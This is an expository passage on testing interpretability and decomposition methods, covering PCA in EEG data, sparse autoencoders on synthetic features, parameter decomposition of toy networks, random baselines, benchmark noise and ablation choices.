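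In another simulation, Dien added two components to real background brain activity from ten people. When he kept two factors, one for each added component, both components came out distorted. Four factors mostly recovered them, and six recovered them more cleanly. The background activity also has structure, and it distorts the other factors if it has none of its own. An analyst who knew there were exactly two brain responses could therefore get a worse answer by keeping only two factors. Dien recommends adding four factors to the initial estimate to see whether the results change.

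PCA across time points also split single components and merged separate ones. When a single component occurred five time points later in the second condition, the method produced two factors, with 74% and 26% of the variance. PCA across electrodes, which looks for a constant scalp pattern, correctly produced one. When two components had the same time course, PCA across time points merged them, even if the experiment changed only one. PCA across electrodes found two factors but mixed part of each component into the other.

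Richards (2004), in *Recovering dipole sources from scalp-recorded event-related-potentials using component analysis*, simulated recordings at 128 electrodes from sources at known places in the brain. When several sources were active at once, both PCA and ICA returned components that combined them. ICA did better when sources had similar scalp patterns but were not active together, as we would expect from its assumption that sources are independent.

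Some researchers avoid components and test only when and where the conditions differ. *Spatiotemporal analysis of experimental differences in event-related potential data*, by Lobaugh, West and McIntosh, reports simulations in which partial least squares found effects only at the time points and electrodes where they were added, while PCA found effects more widely. Partial least squares can locate an effect in this way, but several overlapping responses could still be producing it.

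Misallocation still influences how researchers analyse their data. *Somatosensory omissions reveal action‐related predictive processing* used Geomin rotation because it is less likely than Promax to combine strongly overlapping components. *Effects of interstimulus interval and significance on electrodermal and central measures* ran a separate PCA for each of four combinations of conditions. This prevents a component in one condition from distorting the factors in another, but the researchers have to decide which factors correspond across the analyses. When a component appeared in only one analysis, they lowered the minimum size and searched the others for a counterpart, which makes it easier to find one by chance.

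### Recovering 3,200 known features

Researchers who study neural networks have adopted the same design to test sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations without using a network. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions to serve as features, and made each activation by adding together about 20 of them with varying strengths. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, so its settings matched the data.

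They tested four SAE designs, which differ in how they limit the number of active latents:

- TopK keeps a fixed number of latents on every input, here the 20 strongest.
- BatchTopK keeps the strongest latents across a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs can have more than others.
- JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent and turns off anything below it.
- Matryoshka also requires the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the input by itself, which encourages the SAE to put common, general features there.

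Korznikov and colleagues measured reconstruction by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always predicting the average. They counted a feature as recovered if the cosine similarity between its direction and some latent's direction was above 0.8. Such a match would almost never occur by chance, since the closest of 3,200 random directions in this space typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.35.

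In the first experiment, all 3,200 features were equally common. TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered almost none (BatchTopK found 3), even though they explained about 67% of the variance.

TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to identify the features, so the other designs failed to use it. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK succeeded because its strict limit leaves less room for alternative solutions, but this experiment does not test that explanation. TopK succeeded even though it fixes the number of active features per sample, which varied in this data with a standard deviation of about 4.5. BatchTopK allows for that variation, so it matches the data better.

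The SAE can reconstruct its input well without the right features because it has so many directions available. Twenty perpendicular directions fixed in advance would capture 20% of the variance of a signal spread evenly over 100 dimensions. The SAE can use a different 20 or so of its 3,200 directions for each input, so it can capture much more even if none of them is correct.

In the second experiment, the features varied greatly in frequency, as they seem to in real language models. The most common could occur in about one sample in 16 and the rarest in about one in 316,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three designs recovered between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

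These percentages count every feature equally, however rare. Under the frequencies in this experiment, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activations, and the most common 43% for about 99%. An SAE that recovers only 8% of the features may therefore describe much of what happens on a typical input, but it would be of little use to someone looking for a rare feature. Differences in frequency can't explain the low counts in the first experiment, where all the features were equally common.

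### Larger artificial benchmarks

Concepts such as "dog" and "animal" are related, so random, independent features imitate them poorly. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a more realistic test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and an average of 34 features active at once. Hierarchies contain 10,880 of the features. Within them, a specific feature can occur only with its parent, and two features with the same parent never occur together. Some features also tend to occur together for other reasons. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents because SAEs for real language models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features.

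Chanin and Garriga-Alonso matched each latent to the feature with the closest direction and treated the latent as a detector of that feature. Precision is the share of the latent's activations on which the feature was present, and recall is the share of the feature's occurrences that the latent detected. The F1 score combines them and is 1 for a perfect detector. The best SAE design averaged an F1 of about 0.88, which is the score of a latent with a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.86. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained on labelled examples, averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The activations therefore contained the information needed to detect those features, although the labels gave the probes an advantage.

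Reconstruction was again a poor guide to recovery. The Matryoshka design had the best F1 but reconstructed the activations poorly. Matching pursuit had the best reconstruction but recovered the features poorly. It chooses the latent that best fits the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution and repeats the process on the remainder. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same features into fewer dimensions, matching pursuit explained more of the variance but recovered the features less well. They conclude that it was using accidental overlaps between features to reduce its error.

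Matryoshka was the best design in *SynthSAEBench* but one of three that recovered less than 10% of the features in the second experiment by Korznikov and colleagues. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the two studies calculate their scores differently. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso average over latents, so features that no latent matches don't lower the score. With 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, at least three quarters of the features have no latent of their own, even if every latent is a perfect detector. Korznikov and colleagues divide by the number of features instead. The main comparison in *SynthSAEBench* also left out TopK, so the two studies don't show which design is best.

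Different measures of recovery can give conflicting results even for one SAE. Shi and colleagues describe a comparison in which the latents' directions were most accurate at one level of sparsity, but the latents detected their features best at another. A researcher therefore has to decide whether the directions or the activations matter more.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that a design that fails their test is unlikely to work on a real language model, because the test's features are guaranteed to be linear directions, as SAEs assume. They estimate that these features overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. The argument is plausible but not conclusive, because a real model may have far fewer features, which may make them easier to separate. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows the right number of features or how strongly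 they should be correlated, and that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to include in the test.

In support of the benchmark, they note that several results from real language models also appear in it, including the advantage of probes over SAEs. This is some evidence that the artificial data resemble the real data, though quite different data might produce the same results. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable? (2026)* uses the benchmark to check whether the scores researchers give SAEs on practical tasks rise and fall with how well the SAEs recover the true components. This check is impossible on a real model, whose true components are unknown.

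Some methods do recover nearly everything when few features are active at once. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs (2025)* tested an algorithm called GBA on 4,096 features in 128 dimensions. The data had as many features per dimension as those of Korznikov and colleagues, but each sample contained three features instead of about 20. GBA recovered nearly all the features from 100,000 samples, with each feature appearing about 73 times on average. Cui and colleagues proved that ordinary SAEs also depend on extreme sparsity, and their simulations agree with the proof. Sparsity probably explains part of GBA's success, but Korznikov and colleagues also used a different algorithm, so we can't determine how much by comparing the two results.

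### Dividing the weights of toy networks

All these tests concern activations. To test a method that divides a network's weights, researchers train a toy network on a task so simple that they know what it has to compute. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) and tested it in this way. APD treats all the weights of the network as one long list of numbers θ and writes it as a sum of components, each as long as θ itself:

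θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

The training has three loss terms:

- The faithfulness loss is the mean squared difference between θ and the sum of the components.
- The minimality loss compares the network's output with the output when only the k most important components for that input are left in.
- The simplicity loss penalises active components that extend over more layers than necessary or read and write along more directions than necessary.

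APD finds the k most important components by estimating each one's effect on the output from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when the component changes slightly. Different computations can produce the same output, so in some experiments Braun and colleagues trained the components to reproduce some of the network's internal activations as well as its output.

Their first toy network has to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are input features. It computes ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where x lists the strengths of the features. Take three features, two dimensions and b = 0, with the columns of W pointing in directions 120 degrees apart:

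W = [1 −0.5 −0.5; 0 0.87 −0.87]

If only the first feature is present, x = (1, 0, 0) and WᵀWx = (1, −0.5, −0.5). ReLU sets the negative values to zero, giving the correct output (1, 0, 0). The natural components are the three columns of W, each with zeros in place of the other two. The network gives the same output for this input with only the first column left in.

The two rows of W also add up to W, but they make worse components. If only the second feature is present, the correct output is (0, 1, 0). With only the first row kept, the network outputs (0, 0.25, 0.25), so it needs both rows, whereas it would need only one column. The minimality loss is therefore lower for the columns. If the whole of W were a single component, each input would also need only one component, but that component would use two directions while each column uses one, so the simplicity loss would be higher.

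The second toy network computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons, and the third spreads such functions over several layers. Braun and colleagues report that APD found the known mechanisms in all three networks, to within a small error. The third result matters because neurons, heads and SAE features each lie within a single layer, so dividing the network into any of them would have broken up a mechanism that spans several layers.

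The components are known with less certainty here than in the artificial activations. Braun and colleagues chose the tasks but mostly trained the networks, and a trained network might solve a task in a way its designers did not expect. They also define a network's mechanisms as components that are faithful, minimal and simple. The experiments therefore show that this definition picks out the expected parts of three small networks, but not that it would pick out the right parts of a large one.

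### From APD to random removal

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, report that even on toy networks, APD recovered the known mechanisms only within a narrow range of settings. In particular, the researcher had to choose k, the number of components active at once, which nobody would know for a real network. If k was too high or too low, APD had difficulty finding the best components. APD also needed a lot of memory, because every component was as large as the whole network.

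Gradients can also misrepresent a component's importance. Suppose a network computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x), and a component supplies x = 3. The output is 1, and a small change in x doesn't affect it, so the gradient is zero. But removing the component sets x to 0, and the output falls to 0.

Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) deals with these problems in a different way. It divides each weight matrix into small pieces, each with one read direction and one write direction. For a matrix of 768 by 768, such a piece requires 1,536 numbers instead of 589,824. For every piece and every input, a small trained network predicts a causal importance g between 0 and 1. SPD then multiplies the piece by

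m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with g = 1 always stays in full. One with g = 0 can be anywhere between absent and complete, and one with g = 0.4 keeps at least 40% of its strength.

The full loss has four terms:

L = L_faithfulness + β₁L_random + β₂L_layer + β₃L_importance

The faithfulness term again requires the pieces to add up to the original weights. L_random measures how much the output changes when SPD randomly weakens pieces throughout the network, and L_layer does the same for one layer at a time, which makes training less noisy. L_importance is the sum of all the g values, each raised to a chosen power. Without L_importance, SPD could set every g to 1 and never remove anything. If SPD gives a low g to a piece the network needs, randomly weakening that piece damages the output. SPD therefore has to learn how many pieces each input requires,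 so the researcher no longer has to choose k. The researcher still has to set the coefficients β₁, β₂ and β₃, which determine how much damage to the output is acceptable in return for using fewer pieces.

Bushnaq and colleagues report that SPD recovered the known mechanisms in all three of the earlier toy networks. It also avoided shrinkage, in which the learned weights come out too small. They added two harder tests: a version of the first network with an extra matrix in its hidden layer, and a deeper version of the network whose mechanisms are spread over several layers. SPD succeeded fairly easily on both, while APD was unmanageable. This is good evidence that SPD is more reliable on small networks, because both methods were tested on the same kind of task and judged by the same standard.

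However, each piece that SPD finds lies within a single layer, so someone has to group the pieces of any mechanism that spans several layers. The researchers knew which pieces belonged together in the toy networks, so the tests did not show that SPD could find the groups in a network whose mechanisms are unknown. Bushnaq and colleagues say that larger networks will need a separate algorithm to group the pieces.

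## Comparisons with random baselines

A method that recovers known components from artificial data may still return convincing components from real data that contain none. Researchers can check for this without knowing the true components by removing the structure the method is supposed to find, rerunning the method unchanged, and comparing the results. The result without the structure is called a random baseline. If the baseline components look as good as the original ones, the quality of the original components is not evidence that the structure exists.

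In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal seemed to follow the photographs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) attributes the error to a failure to correct for the number of tests. If an analyst tests 10,000 locations at the 5% level and none of them responds, about 500 will still pass by chance. The paper also reproduces the effect in BERT, an early language model, after replacing its weights with random numbers. Some of the network's principal components still correlated, at the uncorrected 5% level, with whether a film review was positive.

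### What to randomise

To turn the comparison into a test, a researcher makes B randomised versions of the system, applies the method to each and counts the number k that score at least as well as the real system. Then

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

If 4 of 99 randomised networks match the real one, p = (4 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.05. Adding 1 to both counts prevents a p of zero, which no finite number of random versions could justify. With 20 versions, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048, so the test need not take much computation.

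The meaning of a small p depends on what the researcher randomised and what stayed the same.

| Randomised | Unchanged | What a better real score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Labels of the examples | The trained network | The activations carry information about the labels |
| All the network's weights | Its architecture and the text | Training contributed to the result |
| Weights of the layers only | The trained word vectors | The layers added something to the word vectors |
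| Directions in an SAE | The trained network | Learning the directions improved the result |

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares probes on a trained BERT with probes on 100 networks with random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT judged the sentiment of film reviews much better than guessing, but no layer's results differed significantly from those for the same layer in the random networks. A random network still gives the same word similar activations each time, so a probe can learn which words tend to occur in favourable reviews. When the probes had to identify parts of speech, only those on the middle layers of the trained network did better than probes on the random networks.

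For a third task, predicting the latitude and longitude of named places, the experiment used Pythia-160M and randomised only the layers. The trained word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and about 38% after random layers had processed them. The trained layers did somewhat better than the random ones, and by the end of the network their advantage was about 25 times the standard deviation of the random results. A researcher who compared the results with guessing would credit the layers with all the geographical information, although much of it was already in the word vectors.

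### Parallel analysis

PCA returns as many components as there are variables, so the analyst has to decide how many to keep. In 1965, John Horn proposed parallel analysis, which keeps only those components that are larger than the components of random data of the same size. The steps are:

1. Scale each variable to a variance of 1, run PCA and list the variance of each component, largest first.
2. Generate many tables of random numbers with the same numbers of rows and columns as the data, and with unrelated columns.
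3. Run PCA on each table and average the variance of the largest component, of the second largest, and so on. Some analysts use the 95th percentile instead of the average.
4. Compare the two lists from the top, and stop at the first real component that is no larger than its random counterpart.

Here is an example with invented figures for six measurements on 100 people.

| Component | Real data | Random data |
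|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.60 | 1.37 |
| 2 | 1.45 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 1.04 | 1.06 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 0.18 | 0.64 |

Parallel analysis keeps two components. An older rule keeps every component with a variance above 1, because such a component accounts for more variance than a single variable does. That rule would keep three, but three of the components from the random data also have variances above 1. In a sample of 100 people, unrelated variables correlate slightly by chance, and the first few components capture these correlations.

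Kuo, Ha and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Responses in Brain Networks to Social Feedback*, used this test to choose the number of components in the brain responses of 75 adolescents. The participants saw a romantic partner or an unfamiliar peer accept or reject them for an online chat. Based on the comparison with random data, the researchers kept 17 factors over time, which explained 91% of the variance. They kept eight patterns across the scalp for each factor, giving 136 combined components. They then discarded components that explained less than 0.5% of the variance, looked for ones that resembled known brain responses, and analysed four.

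The 17 factors are weak evidence for 17 brain responses because Kuo and colleagues compared the recordings with fully random data, in which successive values are unrelated. A filtered EEG changes smoothly even when no event occurs, so background activity can produce larger factors than fully random data does. Random noise with the same smoothness as the EEG would be a stricter baseline.

Even with a suitable baseline, parallel analysis tests only whether a factor is larger than chance would make it. In Dien's simulation, PCA split one shifting brain response into two factors, and both would probably pass. The test also gives no basis for choosing among the infinitely many rotations of the factors it keeps.

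### Skewed scores and false classes

Mixture models divide people into classes, much as PCA divides signals into factors. In a simple mixture model, each class has a bell-shaped distribution of scores, and fitting the model estimates each class's size, average and spread. Bauer and Curran (2003), in *Distributional Assumptions of Growth Mixture Models*, tested mixture models that sort people by how their scores change over time. They simulated a single population with skewed scores and found that the usual criteria favoured more than one class. The extra class improved the fit because two bell curves together can approximate one skewed curve.

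The effect is easy to reproduce. Suppose 200 people come from one population whose scores follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so most scores are low and a few are very high. Analysts often choose the number of classes with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), for which lower is better:

BIC = −2 × (log-likelihood) + (number of estimated values) × ln(number of people)

The log-likelihood is higher when the model makes the observed scores more probable. A single bell curve with a mean and standard deviation of 1 has an average log-likelihood of −1.419 per person. Now put 78% of the people in a class with a mean of 0.57 and a standard deviation of 0.41, and the other 22% in a class with a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1. The average log-likelihood rises to at least −1.257. One class requires two estimated values and two classes require five, so the expected results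 are

- one class: 2 × 200 × 1.419 + 2 × ln 200 ≈ 578
- two classes: at most 2 × 200 × 1.257 + 5 × ln 200 ≈ 529

BIC clearly favours two classes, although there is only one.

Whether a random baseline catches this error depends on the shape of its scores. If the analyst generates bell-shaped scores, adding a second class will improve the fit far more in the real data than in the random data, so the second class will appear to pass. This does rule out a single bell-shaped population, but the analyst may wrongly conclude that there are two classes. If the baseline came from a single population with the same skew as the real data, the second class would improve the fit equally in both and would fail. Failure wouldn't prove that there is only one class, because a mixture of two real classes can also produce skewed scores. The analyst would need another kind of evidence, such as a treatment that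 affects one class and not the other.

### SAEs on networks with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same reasoning to SAEs. They used Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. For each model, they trained SAEs on the normal network and on four altered versions:

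- a network with random weights throughout, matched to the trained weights in mean and variance
- a network with random weights except for the trained vectors that represent the tokens
- the network as it was before training
- a control, in which the trained network received a new random vector for every token, so that the same word never had the same vector twice

They sampled 100 latents from each SAE and scored how easily another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, could interpret them. Llama read passages in which a latent was active and wrote a description of what activated it. It then used the description to judge whether the tokens marked in other passages were ones that activated the latent. The score is 1 if Llama always rates correct marks above incorrect ones, and 0.5 if it does no better than chance.

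In the largest model, the results for the trained network and the three randomised networks overlapped, while the control was near chance. The randomised networks also resembled the trained one more than the control on measures of reconstruction. The gap between trained and randomised networks was wider in small models, which agrees with Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores separated trained from random one-layer networks. Heap and colleagues tried ten times as much SAE training in two models and got similar results.

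Researchers disagree about whether this result discredits SAEs or only the scores. Heap and colleagues originally titled their paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and Korznikov and colleagues list its finding among the limitations of SAEs, as evidence that SAEs find spurious features. Heap and colleagues instead see the result as a problem with the scores, and deny it means that SAEs fail to find learned features in trained networks.

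Their examples mostly support them. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one latent was active on the word "trainers". The SAE had picked up a real regularity in the activations, because even an untrained network responds to the word consistently. A researcher would be wrong only to treat the latent as evidence of something the network had learned. The descriptions can also be poor. A latent in one of the randomised networks was active on "Stark", as in "Starkville" and "Tony Stark", but Llama described it as representing people or entities with authority over something.

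Heap and colleagues also found a difference that the average score did not show. They measured the entropy of each latent's activity across tokens, which is 0 if the latent is active on only one token and 3 bits if it is equally active on eight. Entropy rose in the later layers of the trained network but stayed low in the randomised networks. Some latents in the trained network were active on many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions. In the randomised networks, latents that were active on more tokens generally had worse descriptions.

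This suggests that SAEs pick up some effects of training. But high entropy alone can't identify these effects, since the control also had high entropy and its latents were nearly impossible to describe. Heap and colleagues call the analysis preliminary. There is strong evidence that a good average score does not show that an SAE has found learned features, but weaker evidence about how many latents in a trained network represent more than individual words.

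### Freezing parts of the SAE

Korznikov and colleagues, who had tested SAEs on artificial data, ran further tests on real language models. They left the networks intact and randomised parts of the SAE. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each latent is active and how strongly, and a decoder, which contains the directions that the SAE adds together. The three baselines restrict one or the other:

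- The frozen decoder keeps its random starting directions throughout training, while the encoder learns normally.
- The soft-frozen decoder can adjust each direction, but only while its cosine similarity with the starting direction stays at 0.8 or above.
- The frozen encoder keeps random weights, so the SAE can learn only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

They trained these baselines and ordinary SAEs on layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, and on layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, which has 32. The SAEs had 73,728 latents for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama. All were trained on the same 500 million tokens.

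The comparison of the SAEs used explained variance and three other measures. Interpretability is how accurately a language model can predict, from a description of a latent, whether the latent is active on a text. Sparse probing picks the latent whose activity best separates texts with and without some property, such as positive sentiment, and measures how accurately that latent alone classifies them. Causal editing replaces some of the latent values for one word, such as "Paris", with the values for another, such as "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French.

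These are the results for the BatchTopK design on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 160 latents active.

| Measure | Trained SAE | Frozen decoder | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

For interpretability, the trained SAE scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen decoder 0.87 or 0.88 (the paper gives both figures), from a single run.

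Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, but it is fairer to say that they come close. Their main comparison uses the best baseline for each measure. The 0.69 for sparse probing comes from the frozen decoder, and the 0.73 for causal editing comes from the soft-frozen one. No single baseline came that close on every measure. Across both models and three runs of each SAE, the trained version was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing.

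The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. Suppose a starting direction r is perpendicular to a true feature f, and both have length 1. The direction 0.8r + 0.6f satisfies the restriction and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with f. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Training can therefore move each latent's direction much closer to one feature, although Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 with any given feature is practically zero.

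They partly answered this objection by tightening the limit. When a latent had to keep a similarity of at least 0.95 to its starting direction, its similarity to a feature perpendicular to that direction could be at most 0.31. Explained variance fell to 0.69, but sparse probing still scored 0.64 and causal editing 0.68. Learned directions alone can't easily explain the editing score. It may depend largely on the encoder, which still learns freely in this baseline.

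Some of the other near-ties come from how the editing score is calculated. It averages one score for changing the intended fact and another for leaving other facts alone. An edit that does nothing gets 0 for the first and 1 for the second, so it scores 0.5 overall. On Llama-3-8B and on layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, every SAE scored between 0.48 and 0.54, trained or not. In one Llama baseline, training failed so badly that the SAE explained none of the variance and had a probing accuracy of exactly 0.5, yet its editing score was 0.485, against 0.527 for the trained SAE. These comparisons are weak evidence about features because even the trained SAEs barely edited anything. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the trained SAE scored 0.72 and the one with a fully frozen decoder scored 0.55, only about a quarter of the trained SAE's gain over 0.5.

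### Why a near-tie counts against the metric

A measure is evidence for learned features only to the extent that a high score is more likely when the features are present than when they are absent. In terms of odds,

odds after the score = odds before × P(score if learned) / P(score if random)

If the score is equally likely whether or not the features are real, it does not change the odds that they are real. A researcher who gave the features a 50% chance of being real before seeing the score should still give them a 50% chance afterwards.

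A near-tie therefore directly undermines the measure. It doesn't show that the trained SAE has found nothing, because the SAE could contain accurate features that the measure can't distinguish from random directions. Evidence against the features would have to come from a test that accurate features are known to pass and the trained SAE fails. The artificial data provided such a test. Korznikov and colleagues likewise present their results as a criticism of current evaluation rather than a judgement on SAEs.

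One of their observations does concern the features themselves. After 5% of one SAE's training, explained variance had reached 0.80, close to its final 0.86, while most decoder directions had hardly moved from their random starting points. The SAE could therefore reconstruct well without first finding new directions. The directions could still have become more meaningful during the remaining 95% of training, when reconstruction improved only a little.

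A large dictionary makes chance successes more likely in sparse probing, because the researcher picks the best of tens of thousands of latents and some will correlate with a given property by accident. The frozen baselines have the same advantage, so comparing the trained SAE with them accounts for it, which a comparison with guessing does not.

### How reliable are the benchmarks?

A small gap between a trained SAE and its baseline can also be noise in the test. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* examines SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for SAEs. One experiment ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the random choices within the test. If the results have a standard deviation of s, two single scores must differ by about

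2.78 × √2 × s = 3.93s

before the difference is significant at the 5% level. The factor 2.78 allows for having estimated s from only five runs, and √2 allows for noise in both scores.

For sparse probing with one latent, s was 0.009, so two scores must differ by about 0.035 to count as different. The gap between 0.72 and 0.69 in the frozen-decoder comparison is smaller than that. This threshold is only a rough guide, because it applies to single evaluations of a different SAE, while Korznikov and colleagues averaged three runs. For the causal editing score, the threshold was 0.004, but it covers only noise from repeating the test. When Korznikov and colleagues repeated their experiment, the trained SAE's editing scores had a standard deviation of 0.049, so the difference between 0.72 and 0.73 is not meaningful.

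Two of the benchmark's tests gave misleading results, not just noisy ones. Targeted Probe Perturbation removes the latents most closely tied to one category and checks whether only the classifier for that category loses accuracy. Spurious Correlation Removal removes latents tied to a misleading cue, such as gender in a classifier of professions, and measures how much the classifier's bias falls. When the tests removed 500 latents, both scores declined as the SAEs trained, so a researcher who trusted them would choose an SAE near its random starting point over the finished one. The audit recommends abandoning both tests.

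The most reliable test was a version of sparse probing with 113 data sets instead of five, but it still distinguished similar SAEs poorly. The audit used four variants of one design, each trained three times. Only seven of 34 scores could confidently separate the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several other tests, a different variant scored best in each of the three training runs.

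Reconstruction also distinguished trained SAEs from frozen ones in every comparison by Korznikov and colleagues. However, the artificial data showed that reconstruction is a poor guide to whether an SAE has found the right features, which is what researchers most want to know.

### Explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that researchers should treat every explanation of a network as an estimate from limited data. They would first state which questions the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure error. The best explanation e is then the one with the smallest average error over the questions q:

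L(e) = average of D(network's answer to q, answer from e)

For a probe, each question is about the label of an example, the permitted explanations are simple classifiers, and D is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for an error. Researchers would report the remaining error, the uncertainty of that estimate, the improvement over suitable random baselines, and any other explanations that do equally well.

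The paper argues that many proposed improvements to methods, including random baselines and limits on the complexity of probes, are already statistical remedies, which researchers have introduced one at a time. This is its reply to the objection that the field needs better methods more than it needs statistics. Tests of usefulness also need a baseline, which answers the objection that an explanation needs only to be useful. Without one, a test can reward chance results, as sparse probing does when the comparison is with guessing. The paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses, and this is sensible provided that researchers then test the hypotheses on new data.

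The paper calls random baselines a low bar. They can show that a result would have appeared without the supposed structure, but they can't show which of several explanations is right if all of them beat chance. In the rotation problem, for example, both divisions of the two-sensor recordings fit perfectly and would beat any random baseline by the same margin. When several mechanisms could produce the behaviour, the paper recommends asking more varied questions, especially about what happens when researchers intervene on particular parts of the network.

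## Ablating and replacing components

Two divisions of a behaviour can fit the same recordings and beat the same random baseline but imply different effects of removing a component. In an artificial network, researchers can easily test these effects by ablation or activation patching. The results are easy to misread because they depend on what replaces the component and on how the rest of the network behaves without it.

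### Necessity, sufficiency and interaction

A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if the behaviour continues when researchers remove everything else. If a network has two copies of the same mechanism, each copy is sufficient and neither is necessary. Researchers also call a component sufficient in a weaker sense if changing it alone changes the network's answer.

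Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, measures these effects with the margin m, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of one particular wrong answer. The effect of intervening on a set of components S is

Δ(S) = m₀ − m(S)

where m₀ is the margin in the untouched network and m(S) is the margin after the intervention. If Δ(S)/m₀ is 0.27, the margin has fallen by 27%. If it is above 1, the network now prefers the wrong answer. The interaction of two components i and j is

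I(i, j) = Δ({i, j}) − Δ({i}) − Δ({j})

When the interaction is zero, the two effects add. It is positive when removing both components does more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone, as with two copies of one mechanism. It is negative when the first removal leaves little for the second to damage.

Whether the effects of removing components add up can depend on the scale used to measure them. Bushnaq and colleagues removed two weight components from their four-layer model and gave it a text in which the next token should close an angle bracket.

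| Removed | Probability of the bracket | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.547 | 0.19 |
| One component | 0.158 | −1.67 |
| The other component | 0.243 | −1.14 |
| Both | 0.046 | −3.03 |

Measured in probability, the separate effects are 0.389 and 0.304 but the joint effect is 0.501, so the interaction is −0.19 and the components seem to overlap. Measured in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), the separate effects are about 1.9 and 1.3 and the joint effect is 3.2, so the interaction is close to zero. Log odds are the better choice here because components contribute to logits, and a probability that has already dropped to 0.158 can't drop much further.

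### What takes the component's place

Zero ablation replaces a component's activation with zero, mean ablation with its average over many inputs, and resampling ablation with its value on another input. The choice of method can change the result. In an invented example, a network's score is 2a + b, where the activation a is 2.5 on every input and b is 3 on half the inputs and −3 on the other half. On an input with b = 3, the score is 8. Zero ablation of a lowers the score to 3, while mean or resampling ablation of a leaves it at 8.

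| Replacement value | Fall in the score if it replaces a | Fall in the score if it replaces b |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5 | 3 |
| Average over all inputs | 0 | 3 |
| Value on an input with b = −3 | 0 | 6 |

A component that has the same value for every input can't carry information about any of them. Zeroing it shows that the network relies on it, but only mean ablation and resampling show that it carries no information about the input. Mean ablation tests whether it matters that a component differs from its average, and resampling tests whether it matters that the component has its value for this input rather than its value for another.

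Zero and mean ablation can also put the network into a state it never reaches by itself. In the example, b is never 0. Resampling uses only values the component takes in normal operation, although they may not occur together with the network's other current activations.

Bushnaq and colleagues found three components of the output of their model's last attention layer that seemed to matter for closing a bracket. Removing two of them lowered the bracket's probability only from 0.547 to 0.498, while removing the third essentially destroyed the prediction. They think the third component mainly sets the usual size of the activations, which many later parts of the model depend on, and has no specific role in closing brackets.

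### A large effect without question-specific content

Yavuz's experiments follow up a demonstration by Goodfire. Qwen3-32B correctly answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". After Goodfire removed 18 neurons, it answered "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left that probability at 0.91. The comparison shows that the 18 neurons affect the answer, but not how many of them the effect requires or what information they carry.

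In the first study, a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered ten questions about capital cities by choosing between two options, such as Paris and Stockholm. Yavuz selected 12 neurons from two layers. These were the six whose removal lowered the margin most and the next six according to a gradient-based estimate. Twelve neurons have 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all.

Zeroing all 12 neurons lowered the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The sum of the neurons' separate effects almost perfectly predicted the effects of zeroing subsets of them (R² = 0.99), and no pair's interaction exceeded the study's threshold. The subsets that lowered the margin most on one wording of a question also lowered it most on other wordings, and zeroing the same 12 neurons lowered the margin by 24% on ten new questions.

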